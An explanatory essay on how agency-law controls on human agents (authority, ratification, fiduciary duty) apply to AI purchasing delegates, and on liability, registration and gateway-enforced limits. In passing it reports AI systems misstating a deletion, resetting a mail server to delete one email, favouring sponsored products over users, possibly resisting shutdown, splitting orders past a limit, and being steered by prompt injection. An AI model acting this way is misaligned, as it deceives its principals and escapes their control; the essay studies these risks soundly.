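# Why the controls that bound human agents' authority can fail for AI delegates

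## How human agents are kept within their authority

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others. A company can rent an office or order paper only through somebody, and most individuals at some point let a lawyer, broker or estate agent act for them. The principal is the person or organisation for whom someone acts. The agent is the person who acts, and who can change the principal's legal position by doing so. The counterparty, whom lawyers usually call the third party, is the other side of the deal, such as a landlord, dealer or bank.

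AI systems have begun to do some of this work, buying things, negotiating terms and accepting contracts for the people who deploy them. Much of the advice on keeping them within bounds comes from the rules for human agents, such as setting a spending limit or making somebody liable for what the system does. But those rules may depend on unstated facts about people, so it helps to see first how they work on people.

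In the United States the usual starting point is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law by a private body, the American Law Institute. It isn't legally binding in itself, but judges rely on it. The Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a federal appeals court applying it as the federal common law of agency in a dispute over an unwanted text message. According to the Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency begins when one person shows that she wants another to act for her and under her control, and the other agrees. Deborah DeMott's *Disloyal Agents* (2007) distinguishes agents from other hired help by their power to create rights and obligations for the principal. Someone who orders furniture in a firm's name can commit the firm to the purchase, while a garage mechanic who repairs its van uses judgement on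 the firm's behalf but cannot commit it to anything.

### The chair order

Suppose a firm authorises its office manager to buy chairs for up to $5,000, and she orders $8,000 worth from a dealer in the firm's name. The Restatement classes all employees as agents, including her, though *Relationships of Trust* (2015) treats the extent of an employee's duty of loyalty as a troublesome question. Does the firm have to pay?

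It does if she had actual authority. An agent has actual authority when, at the moment she acts, she reasonably believes that the principal wants her to do it, based on what the principal has told or shown her. With a plain cap of $5,000, the manager cannot reasonably believe that. But instructions are often less clear. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a boss who gives an assistant an urgent document that must arrive 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then takes a phone call before the assistant can ask any questions. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over a $75 postal service. Nobody mentioned $150, but the assistant probably had implied authority to spend it, because a reasonable person would have read the instruction that way. Similarly, if the firm had told the manager "around $5,000, and they must be here by Monday", and the only dealer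 who could deliver by Monday wanted $5,600, she might well have had authority to pay it. It would be hard to argue the same for $8,000.

The manager has apparent authority if the dealer reasonably believes she is authorized to place the order and that belief comes from something the firm said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) contrasts this with actual authority, which also requires a reasonable belief based on the principal's conduct, but the belief must be the agent's rather than the third party's. Suppose the firm gave the manager her title, opened an account with the dealer, and has paid three earlier invoices of about $8,000 without objection. The dealer can then reasonably believe she is authorized to place another $8,000 order, and the contract binds the firm for the full amount despite a cap the dealer never heard of. She would have no apparent authority if the dealer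 had only her own assurance to go on, or if the firm had written to the dealer that orders above $5,000 need a director's signature.

The firm must pay for the order even though it had forbidden it. Alexi's *Contract Formation the Principal and the Third Party* presents this as a choice between two innocent parties, one of whom must bear the loss. The result may seem harsh, but the firm had the better chance to find out whether the manager was trustworthy, and losses of this kind are arguably a cost of doing business through other people. Desai and Riedl add that if principals could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones, no dealer could rely on an agent, and agents would then be of little use to principals.

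After paying the dealer, the firm can claim its loss from the manager, such as whatever it fails to recover when it resells the surplus chairs. An agent has a duty to act only within her actual authority and to follow lawful instructions. The manager breached that duty regardless of what the dealer believed. In Alexi's terms, she had the power to bind the firm but not the right. The result is different if the cap was ambiguous and she read it sensibly. According to a teaching text from Sophia, an agent who acts reasonably in the circumstances does not owe damages merely because the principal later repudiates the deal.

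If the manager had no apparent authority either, the firm owes the dealer nothing. But by ordering in the firm's name, she implicitly promised that she had the power to do so. Under the Restatement, she is liable to the dealer for breaking that promise, including for lost profit, unless the dealer knew she lacked the power. If she had never mentioned the firm, she would be personally liable on the contract, even for an order within her limit, because the dealer would have been relying on her credit alone.

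Finally, suppose the chairs arrive and the firm keeps them. The American Law Institute defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", and DeMott's *Ratification* explains that it puts the principal in the same position as if the agent had acted with actual authority. A principal can ratify by conduct, so if a director sees the invoice and has the staff unpack everything, the firm owes $8,000. It cannot keep the chairs and offer $5,000, because a principal must ratify the whole transaction or none of it. The principal must also know the material facts, so using the chairs for a week before anyone in charge has seen the price does not count as ratification. It must also act before events make ratification unfair to the dealer.

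Ratification usually frees the manager from liability as well. The dealer has a buyer and so has no claim against her, and the firm has approved the act it might have complained about. Under the Restatement, however, she cannot use the ratification as a defense against the firm if the firm ratified only to avoid a loss, for instance because sending the chairs back would cost more than keeping them.

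### Five restraints

All of these rules determine who pays after something has gone wrong. Most office managers with a $5,000 spending limit never order $8,000 worth of chairs, and the risk of being sued is only part of the reason.

Economists who study delegation worry about two gaps in what the principal knows, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) finds both in AI systems too. A job candidate knows more about her own competence than the employer does, so the employer may choose badly (adverse selection). After hiring her, the employer cannot easily tell how well or how honestly she is working, so she may slack or cheat (moral hazard). A restraint on agents can help by selecting good ones, deterring bad acts, exposing them, or leaving time to correct them, but few restraints do all four.

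**Personal liability** mainly deters agents from exceeding their authority. According to Desai and Riedl, a human agent who does so can become liable for the deal, go without reimbursement, lose pay she has already earned, face criminal penalties, and owe punitive damages if she was disloyal. The same body of law rewards agents for staying within their authority by requiring the principal to cover the expenses and legal costs they incur there, so the assistant gets the $150 back. Liability also helps expose bad acts, because agents must keep accounts and tell the principal about material facts. Those facts include the agent's own breaches, as Kolt points out, and the agent must show that she disclosed enough. Liability is a weak way to select agents, because someone with no savings has little to lose in a lawsuit and might be the most willing to take the job.

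Reputation helps firms choose agents and deters those agents from behaving badly or carelessly. The firm probably hired the manager partly on a previous employer's recommendation, and she will want a good one from this firm. Reputation works without a court, so it can deter acts far too small to sue over, such as wasting $300 on a careless order. But somebody has to notice the careless order, connect it with her name, and mention it to the next employer. Reputation also does little to deter someone who is about to retire or leave the trade.

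Licensing screens some agents before they can take clients. An office manager needs no licence to buy chairs, but a broker or lawyer who handles the firm's office lease usually does. Licensed agents must first pass an examination and a background check, which helps when clients cannot judge competence themselves. The threat of losing the licence also deters misconduct, perhaps more than damages do, because the agent's livelihood depends on it. A board that hears complaints and publishes its decisions exposes misconduct that a single client would have kept quiet about. Licensing is also linked to liability. Desai and Riedl note that an agent with special skills or knowledge must take the care that fits them, so a court will expect more of the broker than of the office manager.

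Professional socialization is what people absorb in training and from colleagues about how the job is done. It filters out some people who never take to the work, and it deters misconduct by making certain moves feel shameful or keeping them from coming to mind. It may matter more for how people interpret their instructions. Suppose the manager had placed two orders of $4,000 on successive days. Each is under $5,000, but anyone who has worked in an office knows that this is cheating. She also knows that the cap probably includes delivery, that she ought to ask if the only decent chairs come to $5,200, and that buying from her brother's shop without telling anyone would look bad. According to Kolt, the Restatement's commentary requires this kind of interpretation: an agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants, and sometimes ask for clarification. Most people learn what counts as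 "reasonable" through socialization. It also helps expose violations, since a bookkeeper with the same habits would wonder about the two orders.

The slow speed of human work also helps keep agents within their authority, though nobody designed it as a restraint. It gives other people time to notice when an agent oversteps, even though it plays no part in selecting agents or deterring them. The manager spends an afternoon choosing chairs. The dealer's confirmation arrives in a shared inbox, delivery takes two weeks, and an invoice follows. At any of these points a colleague may see the figure and telephone the dealer. Slowness also limits the damage, because one person cannot place four hundred orders in a morning.

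Some of the formal law tacitly depends on this delay. The Restatement's commentary, which Desai and Riedl quote, assumes that a principal can assess the agent's performance, give new instructions and end the relationship at any point. Revoking the manager's authority takes effect only when she has notice of it. The firm must also tell the dealer, because her apparent authority continues for as long as the dealer can reasonably believe in it. When the agent is a person, the firm usually has hours or days to do this. In a 1960 passage that Kolt reproduces, Norbert Wiener, an MIT professor and a founder of cybernetics, warned about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to step in before it is complete. He argued that whoever starts such a machine had better be quite sure of the purpose they have put into it.

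### Why the written limit can be short

A mandate states what someone may do for a principal, up to what limit and for how long. The manager's mandate was one sentence long, and it did not forbid her to take a payment from the dealer, sell the firm her own old furniture through a friend, or pass the firm's expansion plans to a rival while discussing delivery dates.

An agent owes the principal a fiduciary duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. Desai and Riedl cite the commentary in the Restatement of Agency, which says this duty "make[s] it unnecessary" for the principal to spell out in detail all that the agent may and may not do. More specific duties follow from it. An agent may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business, even where bribery law does not forbid it. She may not deal with the principal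 on behalf of the other side, or use the principal's property or confidential information for herself or anyone else. The principal can consent to any of this, but under the American Law Institute's rules the consent counts only if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly and discloses the facts that would matter to the principal's judgement.

A principal could never write everything down. The Restatement acknowledges that control over an agent will be incomplete in practice because, in a line Kolt quotes, "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". A principal who supervises closely enough to do without trust uses up most of the time that delegation was meant to save.

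A firm can rely on a one-sentence instruction because the agent who reads it can lose money and her reputation, has learned what loyalty at work looks like, and works slowly enough for someone to catch a lapse. The law of agency gives her duties that a court can enforce, but legal duties don't restrain her by themselves. These other restraints mean that the firm seldom needs to go to court. Without them, it would have to write a far longer instruction or check every order itself.

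### What an AI delegate is

An AI delegate is an AI system that transacts, negotiates or makes commitments for a principal. OpenAI's Operator, an early example released in January 2025, typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries and book flights. Computer scientists commonly call such systems "agents", but the word is misleading in law. Kleinberger (2011) tells law students that a computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The Restatement's commentary classes programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them, though Kolt notes that it limits this to programs "at present".

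The core of an AI delegate is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. The company that trains it is the developer. The person or company that puts it to work is the deployer, and is often somebody else. The model by itself only writes. What makes it a delegate is the software around it, which Kolt describes under the headings of planning, memory and tool use. Alongside the model, then, there are:

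- instructions, which include the developer's and deployer's standing rules as well as the mandate for the task in hand;
- tools, meaning connections through which the model's output can run a search, fill in a form or send an order to a shop's computers;
- credentials, such as a login or a card number, which lead those other computers to accept the order;
- memory, which is stored text or data that the system can look up later.

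When such a system does the manager's job, it receives the sentence about chairs and $5,000, and the model writes a plan. The model then writes a request to a search tool, the surrounding software runs the search, and the results come back to the model as text. The model compares prices, picks a dealer and writes an order, which the software sends with the firm's card details. The system saves a note of the purchase in memory. The dealer's product page and the firm's spending limit have both reached the model as text.

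An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and context. A deployer can run one instance or thousands, and some systems start more instances themselves. AutoGPT, an experimental system from 2023, could already create subagents to help with a task.

Set beside the office manager, an AI delegate differs in a good many ways.

- It owns nothing, so there is nothing for a court to take.
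- It has no career to protect and holds no licence of the kind a broker holds.
- It acquired its habits from text and from its developer's training, without years among colleagues.
- It can finish an order in seconds and go straight on to the next.
- Its deployer can copy it, and every copy may read the same $5,000 limit as its own.
- Its developer can alter or replace the model partway through a task.
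- A counterparty can try to talk it round, or can hide text in a web page that the system wrongly treats as an instruction (prompt injection).
- Its deployer can make it report what it does. Desai and Riedl think software has little room to disobey such a requirement, where a human agent has a great deal.

Specialists disagree about whether existing methods can control AI agents. Kolt concludes that incentives, monitoring and sanctions, the conventional means of controlling agents, might not work on AI systems, and calls for new technical and legal infrastructure. Desai and Riedl agree that software does not fear penalties the way a person does, but think existing engineering can limit what it does, perhaps more tightly than the law limits people.

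There are four views on how to respond. The first is that existing law is enough, because it can hold the people behind the AI to account. The second is that limits should be built into the systems through which an AI acts, such as the payment network or the shop's software, so that an order over the limit fails. The third is that the AI itself must be answerable, or at least law-abiding. The fourth, and most cautious, is that software may search, compare and draft, but people should keep the power to make commitments.

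## The view that existing law can hold the people behind the AI to account

A court can decide who should pay for an AI delegate's mistakes without deciding whether software can be guilty. On this view, the parties to sue are the company that trained the model and the firm that gave it a task and a payment card number, and courts already know how to deal with both.

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount, which the airline then refused to honour. According to Desai and Riedl, the airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", and that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this defence in 2024. The case was a small claim about a wrong statement, not an unauthorised purchase, and the ruling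 doesn't bind other courts. Still, the tribunal needed no special law on AI, and it is hard to see why a customer should fare worse because an airline has replaced a clerk with a program.

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* for a general rule that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI in place of a human agent. Otherwise a firm could avoid legal duties by replacing staff with software. California has partly prevented this. Srinivasan (2026) explains in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* that the state's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

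The view requires the people behind an AI to fear a lawsuit, even if the AI does not. Whether they do is a question of evidence. The view also requires a legal way to hold them responsible for what the AI does.

### The agent has to be a person

Agency law is the most obvious route, but the Restatement's definition requires the agent to be a *person*. Legal scholar Adrian McCullagh reaches the same result from British, Australian and American law in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026). He argues that current AI systems have no legal personality, so they cannot give legal assent, take on fiduciary duties, hold property or bear responsibility.

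The definition matters because agency law works by giving agents duties and letting them be sued for breaching those duties. The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that programming a system to behave dutifully doesn't create a legal duty.

Suppose the firm from the chair order replaces its office manager with an AI buyer. It gives the system its card details and tells it to spend up to $5,000 on chairs, but the system orders $8,000 worth from a dealer the firm has never used. If the AI buyer cannot be an agent, it has neither actual nor apparent authority, and the firm might claim that nobody ordered chairs on its behalf. A court is unlikely to accept that claim. Lawyers can argue against it in several ways, which don't all leave the loss with the same party.

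### The AI as an instrument

The simplest way to hold the firm to account is to treat its AI buyer as equipment, which makes the order the firm's own, just as if a director had typed it. Contract law depends on what a party outwardly expressed, which Ayres and Balkin restate as what a reasonable person would have taken the party to intend. The dealer received an ordinary order in the firm's name with a working card, so the firm owes $8,000.

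That is a worse result for the firm than it would have had with a human being. If the manager had placed the same order with a new dealer, who had only her word for her authority, the firm would have owed nothing. With the AI buyer, the $5,000 cap never limited anybody's authority. It was a private note from the firm to its own equipment, and the dealer had no reason to know of it. The firm has also lost the manager as someone to claim against. It may have a claim against the company that supplied the software, if the contract with that company leaves it one. (Card-network rules may move the money again afterwards.)

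A US appeals court reasoned in much this way about an AI assistant in August 2026. The Ninth Circuit set aside an injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity, an AI company whose assistant visited Amazon's site for users. According to the JOLT Digest, a publication of Harvard's law and technology journal, the judges thought that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. Their reason was that the assistant ran through the browser on the user's own machine, so Perplexity itself never communicated directly with Amazon's servers. The case was about access to computers, though, not a contract, and it leaves open what happens when the assistant runs on its maker's servers.

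### Contracts between machines

Legislatures wrote something like the instrument approach into statute long before language models could make purchases. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts an action or responds to a message without a person reviewing it. Despite the name, the Act's official commentary treats such a program as a tool of whoever uses it.

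Two electronic agents can make a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", in Connecticut's wording, which Ayres and Balkin quote. If the AI buyer places an order with the dealer's automated system, the firm therefore can't get out of the contract by proving that nobody there knew about the order. The Act leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law.

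Its rule on correcting errors protects only an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with the other side's electronic agent. Suppose a director types 80 chairs instead of 8 on the dealer's site, and the site gives her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She can undo the order if she tells the dealer promptly, takes reasonable steps to return the chairs and hasn't used or benefited from them. The dealer can't remove this right in its terms and conditions.

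None of this helps when the AI buyer makes the mistake. Under the Act, the general law of mistake governs that case, and the firm's best hope is usually to show that the dealer knew, or had reason to know, that something was wrong. An order for 400 chairs from an office of twelve people might give the dealer reason to know, but an order for $8,000 worth of chairs probably wouldn't.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It is a template for national legislatures and has no force until a country enacts it. It adds an express rule for attributing an automated system's actions to a person. The parties can agree on a procedure for attribution. If they don't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to take that action.

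The Model Law also bars the other side from relying on an automated system's act if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Both conditions are hard to meet in the chair case. Anyone who deploys a language model has some reason to expect that it will misread an instruction, and a dealer who receives a plausible order has little reason to suspect anything. The rule would help with the 400 chairs, but the statutes do little to enforce a spending limit against a dealer who never heard of it.

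### Agency rules without an agent

Another approach uses agency law's questions without claiming that the AI is an agent. Courts would then have to apply words like "believe" and "intend" to software, and Ayres and Balkin offer a way to do that.

They start from the fact that much of the law depends on what somebody knew or meant. A program has no intentions in the human sense, so a person could avoid such rules by letting a program do the act. They propose two devices that courts already use for people, whose minds can't be read, and for corporations, which have no minds. A court can ascribe an intention by presuming that an AI intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or it can ignore intention and compare the conduct with an outside standard, usually reasonable care. Either way, the people who design or use the AI would be held liable. A company that uses AI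 for fiduciary work, such as looking after a client's savings, would have to meet the higher standard of a fiduciary.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers what a defendant actually thought mainly to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for online threats understood that he was putting others in fear, because a stricter rule might deter people from lawful speech. A program has no liberty to protect, and fear of prosecution does not silence it. A strict rule may still deter firms from using the program, but Ayres and Balkin want firms to bear the cost of the risks they create and to weigh that cost when deciding whether to use AI at all.

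Their method fits the chair order quite well, because the test in agency law is already how a reasonable person would have read the instruction. A court can apply that test to an AI buyer without deciding what it believed. Under the looser instruction with the Monday deadline, an order for $5,600 would be as sensible from the AI buyer as from the manager, and the firm would have little to complain about to its supplier. An order for $8,000 would not be a sensible reading of that instruction.

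As with the manager, the dealer's position depends on what the firm said or did. The firm gave the AI buyer its card details and access to its account, which helps the dealer somewhat, but a notice of the cap sent to the dealer's system would still protect the firm.

In that case the analogy is incomplete. The dealer could have sued the manager on her implied promise that she had authority, but the AI buyer can't make such a promise, so a dealer who loses against the firm may have nobody else to sue.

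Desai and Riedl also apply agency law "only by analogy", but they use it mainly as a specification for engineers, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. They argue that computer scientists already have a theory of agents, but that it concerns whether a system does what its user wants. It has little room for third parties such as the dealer, and none for loyalty or conflicts of interest. Suppose the company that supplies the AI buyer earns a commission from two furniture chains, and the system buys decent chairs from one of them for $4,900 when the same chairs cost $4,200 elsewhere. The system would pass a test of whether it followed its instruction. A human agent would have had to disclose the commission and get the firm's consent, and Desai and Riedl want developers to train systems for that duty. They also want systems to explain themselves in time for the user to stop or correct an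 act.

They describe this as soft law, meaning expectations that governments do not directly enforce. A developer who ignored the duty of loyalty in training would not owe the firm damages for that reason alone. So their proposal supplements the first view's claim about liability but can't replace it. Kolt doubts that even the liability half of agency law works for software.

Desai and Riedl object to how Ayres and Balkin talk about AI. They warn that judges who get used to saying that programs intend things and owe duties may come to treat programs as persons, which would give the programs rights and shield the companies behind them from liability. The disagreement is partly about wording, since Ayres and Balkin insist throughout that people are the responsible parties, but not entirely, because Air Canada's lawyers did try to shield the company this way.

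Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, try to keep the useful part of this language without the risk. They separate status (whether something is a legal person) from attribution (whose intention the law takes an act to express). As Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* quotes them, "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target." They suggest five factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional:

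- how far the system went beyond what a person directed;
- whether it kept pursuing a goal past obstacles;
- whether its designers meant people to trust it;
- how well anyone can explain what it did;
- where and with whom it was operating.

An AI buyer that responded to a refused payment by splitting the order into two smaller ones would do badly on the first two items on the list. No court has adopted the list as a test.

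### The company that runs the AI as the agent

Many firms will pay a purchasing service to run an AI buyer for them. Because the service is a company, it is a legal person and can be the firm's agent in the full sense. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of LitAI, an imaginary literary agency whose AI systems pitch manuscripts to publishers. LitAI is the author's agent. The paper rejects the idea that the AI might be a subagent, someone to whom an agent passes on work, because a subagent must be personally liable and must put the author's interests ahead of LitAI's. LitAI is therefore answerable for everything its systems do.

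This restores most of the original chair case. The service owes the firm loyalty and obedience, and the firm can sue it for ignoring the $5,000 cap. If the service had no authority to place the order, the dealer can sue it too. This may be the best available arrangement for both the firm and the dealer, at least on paper.

*Agents Aren't Agents* questions how much the customer gains in practice. Providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability, require arbitration and rule out class actions. It is also hard to tell where the provider's loyalty lies when the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it and the company that built a product around it have each given it instructions, some of which override the customer's. Customers may also be wrong about whose AI they are using. On the paper's analysis, someone who asks an airline's own AI to find a cheap flight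 is at best the third party in a transaction with the airline. A firm that types its needs into the chair dealer's assistant is in the same position and has no delegate of its own.

### Chains of companies and ownerless software

The discussion so far has assumed one AI with a few people behind it. Srinivasan argues that this is already out of date, since one company's AI now often passes parts of a task to systems built by others. For example, the AI buyer might use a second company's system to compare prices, and that system might query a third company's stock database. If one system gives the price of a pair of chairs and another treats it as the price of a single chair, the firm could end up with twice as many chairs as it wanted, even though each system's output is defensible on its own.

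Under AB 316, none of the three companies can blame the AI, but the statute does not settle which of them must pay. Product liability's rules for component parts assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, whereas here a program chose them during the task. Joint liability requires evidence of what each system contributed. Srinivasan therefore wants lawmakers to act before courts have to improvise, by requiring records of the exchanges between systems. The dealer can mostly ignore these problems because it still has a contract with the firm. The firm faces them when it looks for someone to reimburse it.

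It is harder to hold anyone to account when there is no firm. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* carries the abstract of an article by Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, who sorts deployments into three categories. In the first, one company builds and deploys the AI. In the second, the developer and deployer are separate but known. In the third, nobody can identify either.

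Suppose the AI buyer stays within its $5,000 limit but buys from another AI, which takes the money and ships nothing. If a furniture company built and runs the seller, the firm can sue that company. If the furniture company got the software from a developer, there are two possible defendants, and they can argue over each one's share of the liability. If nobody can find out who launched the seller, the firm has no one to sue, even though its claim is good.

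Rajagopalan tests five doctrines on these categories and concludes that all five fail in the third because there is no one to bear the responsibility. Agency law makes a principal pay, but here nobody can name the principal. Products liability requires a manufacturer or seller, enterprise liability requires a business that runs the activity, and negligence requires a person who failed to take care. Strict liability does not require fault, but a claimant must still name a defendant.

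Rajagopalan thinks it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a legislature to make the AI seller a legal person. Nonhuman legal persons have existed for two thousand years, among them the Roman *universitas* (a corporate body), the business corporation, the Hindu idol and the *waqf* (an Islamic endowment). All of them have acted through human officeholders whom a court can find, question, prosecute and replace. Personhood alone would let the firm name the AI seller as the defendant in its lawsuit, but the AI would have no representative and no assets, and the court would have no way to make it stop.

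Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, describes several ways existing law could fail to hold anyone behind an AI to account. The person who launched the AI may die or disappear. One AI may start another, and so on, until nobody can trace the last to the first. Some platforms already let people create AI agents with no activity logs, no off switch and a cryptocurrency balance. Pearson also lists AIs controlled by a shell company with no assets or by someone in a country such as North Korea. In those cases, better identification alone would not help, because a firm might know exactly whom to sue and still recover nothing.

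Rajagopalan proposes a six-layer remedy drawn from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. For an AI that sells furniture, the layers would work roughly as follows, though the accounts of verification, traceability and suspension are inferred from the names of those layers.

- **Registration:** a person or company puts its name down as responsible for the AI.
- **Identification:** the AI presents its registered identifier whenever it acts, so that the buyer sees it before paying and a court can follow it later.
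- **Verification:** someone checks that the identifier and the details behind it are genuine.
- **Financial responsibility:** before the AI can hold a wallet or make transactions, the responsible party shows financial backing in proportion to what the AI may do.
- **Lifecycle traceability:** the record stays accurate when the AI changes owner or its developer alters it.
- **Suspension:** an authority can stop the AI from trading.

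Little of this is existing law. Werbach, who also proposes a register, argues in *Agents, Inc* that tort, contract and agency law cannot close the gap alone. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, counts registration and identification of autonomous agents among the legal infrastructure that governments still have to create. The first view is therefore strong when a solvent company stands behind the AI. But it assumes that there is a defendant, and for the ownerless seller its defenders need a new statute to provide one.

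A register also has to cover people who don't want to register. Rajagopalan borrows an answer from maritime law, under which a ship can face enforcement simply for having no flag. In passages that Pearson quotes, an AI that cannot show a registration is like a stateless vessel, "presumptively unlawful", and every compliant provider may refuse to serve it. Pearson replies that some providers won't comply, some people will run AIs on their own hardware, and others will steal credentials, so the scheme would mostly catch AIs that were already fairly law-abiding. This objection is serious if the aim is to stop fraud, but it matters less to the firm buying chairs, which could have its AI buyer pay only registered sellers.

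## The view that limits must be enforced by the systems an AI acts through

People who hold the second view want to put the spending limit in the software between the AI buyer and the firm's money, such as the dealer's checkout or the payment company's computers. There, the limit holds even if the AI buyer has misread its instructions. They would rather an $8,000 chair order failed than rely on a lawsuit, which starts after the firm has lost the money.

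Hard limits take work to build, and they block some orders the firm would have wanted. Their supporters therefore need to show that the ordinary ways of controlling an agent don't work on software. Kolt makes that case in the most detail.

### Why pay, supervision and penalties don't carry over

Kolt sorts the ordinary controls by when they act. Incentives come before the agent starts, monitoring happens while she works, and enforcement follows afterwards.

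A firm can offer its office manager a bonus for coming in under budget, but an AI buyer has no use for one. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Kolt thinks training an AI to care about its own money would create new conflicts of interest. He adds that incentives often address the wrong fault. Human agents do harm when they put themselves first, as when a chief executive gains at the shareholders' expense, but AI systems often do harm because they aren't good enough at the task. For example, a customer service system may misstate the company's policy when it meets an unfamiliar question, and offering it a reward would not give it the right answer.

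Monitoring is expensive even with people, and Kolt expects it to cost far more when AI systems work at superhuman speed and scale. Some tasks, such as running an online shop, are also hard to judge while they are under way. Human supervisors may struggle to judge the system's work at all, since the firm may have bought it because it does the job better than they can. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways. Even a monitor that works perfectly only reports the $8,000 order, so a separate control is needed to stop it.

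A principal can enforce limits on a human agent by dismissing the agent, seeking a legal penalty or letting the agent's reputation suffer. The firm can switch off its AI buyer, though that may be costly if the business depends on it, and Kolt cites research on systems that might resist being switched off. The AI buyer itself has nothing to lose from a fine or a damaged reputation.

AI systems are easier to watch than people in some respects. They can record everything they do, and researchers can run experiments on them that nobody could run on an employee. Kolt wants to build on this with what he calls visibility: identifiers that show when an AI is involved, real-time tracking, logs, and more access for outside auditors.

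Kolt pairs visibility with liability for the people behind the AI. Courts would consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. He warns against borrowing agency law's usual test, under which a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control it had, because a deployer could then reduce its liability by controlling its AI less. He prefers the Restatement's rule, which holds principals liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. But that rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt isn't sure this restriction suits systems that behave so unpredictably.

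*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) challenges the analogy with human agents more directly. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas several companies and the user all steer an AI delegate at once, and the user can't see most of what the others have done. Outsiders can also steer it through prompt injection, whereas a dealer can offer a human manager a bribe but can't directly change her thoughts.

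They also argue that AI systems can't perform an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. An agent can't disclose what it has done unless it knows. They describe an AI that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names, when it had removed them from a stored file but still had them in its current session. Another reset an entire mail server to delete one email. The loyalty example complicates Kolt's point about competence. In a study of 23 models, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents when a company's instructions pushed them that way, so they did what the company told them to do at the user's expense.

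In their view, the courts cannot easily make up for this either. Harm is difficult to trace through a chain of companies. An employer's liability for its staff also fits AI badly, because courts decide whether an employee was acting within the job by looking at things like drunkenness or private motives.

Cheong and colleagues concede that their examples may be out of date within a year, and better models could make fewer of these mistakes. Their more lasting argument is that an AI's principal or provider has to work out in advance what care requires and build it in. With a human agent, a court can measure conduct against a general duty of care after the event.

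### Moving the limit outside the model

In the simplest AI buyer, the $5,000 limit is only text in the model's input, and the card details work for any amount. Four changes would make the limit harder to exceed.

The firm first turns its sentence about chairs into a mandate, a structured statement with an account, a maximum and an expiry date. It then adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the AI buyer changed $5,000 to $8,000, the signature would no longer match the mandate.

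The firm then replaces the card number, which works for whoever has it, with a credential that carries the mandate's limits and works only for purchases within them.

A gateway sits between the model and its tools. It checks each of the model's requests against the mandate and blocks those that don't fit. Because the gateway is code with fixed rules, a persuasive paragraph on a dealer's website has no effect on it. This works only if the AI has no way around the gateway, such as a second payment card saved in the browser.

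Finally, whenever one AI passes work to another, the second may receive less authority than the first but never more. Human agents face a stricter rule. Kolt explains that they generally can't appoint a subagent unless they reasonably believe the principal consents, or unless an emergency arises and they can't reach the principal.

### One purchase through a chain of AIs

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives exact definitions for most of this. A scope, S = (R, A, D, X), describes what someone in the chain may do. R is the set of resources they may use, A the types of action, D the classes of data, and X the pairs of actions they may not combine. At each handover the gateway works out the new scope from the delegator's scope and the scope that goes with the recipient's role:

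S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The recipient keeps only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both scopes, and takes on every prohibition that appears in either.

Suppose a director asks an AI orchestrator, a system that divides a job and hands out the parts, to furnish a meeting room. The orchestrator measures up from the floor plan and gives the buying to a sub-agent, which uses a payment tool. Their scopes might look like this, with a ceiling on damage in the last row:

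| | Director | Orchestrator | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Shops A, B, C; floor plan; furniture account; payroll account | Shops A, B, C; floor plan; furniture account | Shops A, B; furniture account |
| Actions | Search, read files, email outsiders, pay | Search, read files, email outsiders, pay | Search, pay |
| Data | Public, internal, confidential | Public, internal | Public, internal |
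| Forbidden pairs | None | Read files + email outsiders | Read files + email outsiders |
| Damage ceiling | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Suppose the sub-agent's role normally includes shop D and the power to issue refunds. The orchestrator had neither, so the sub-agent loses both.

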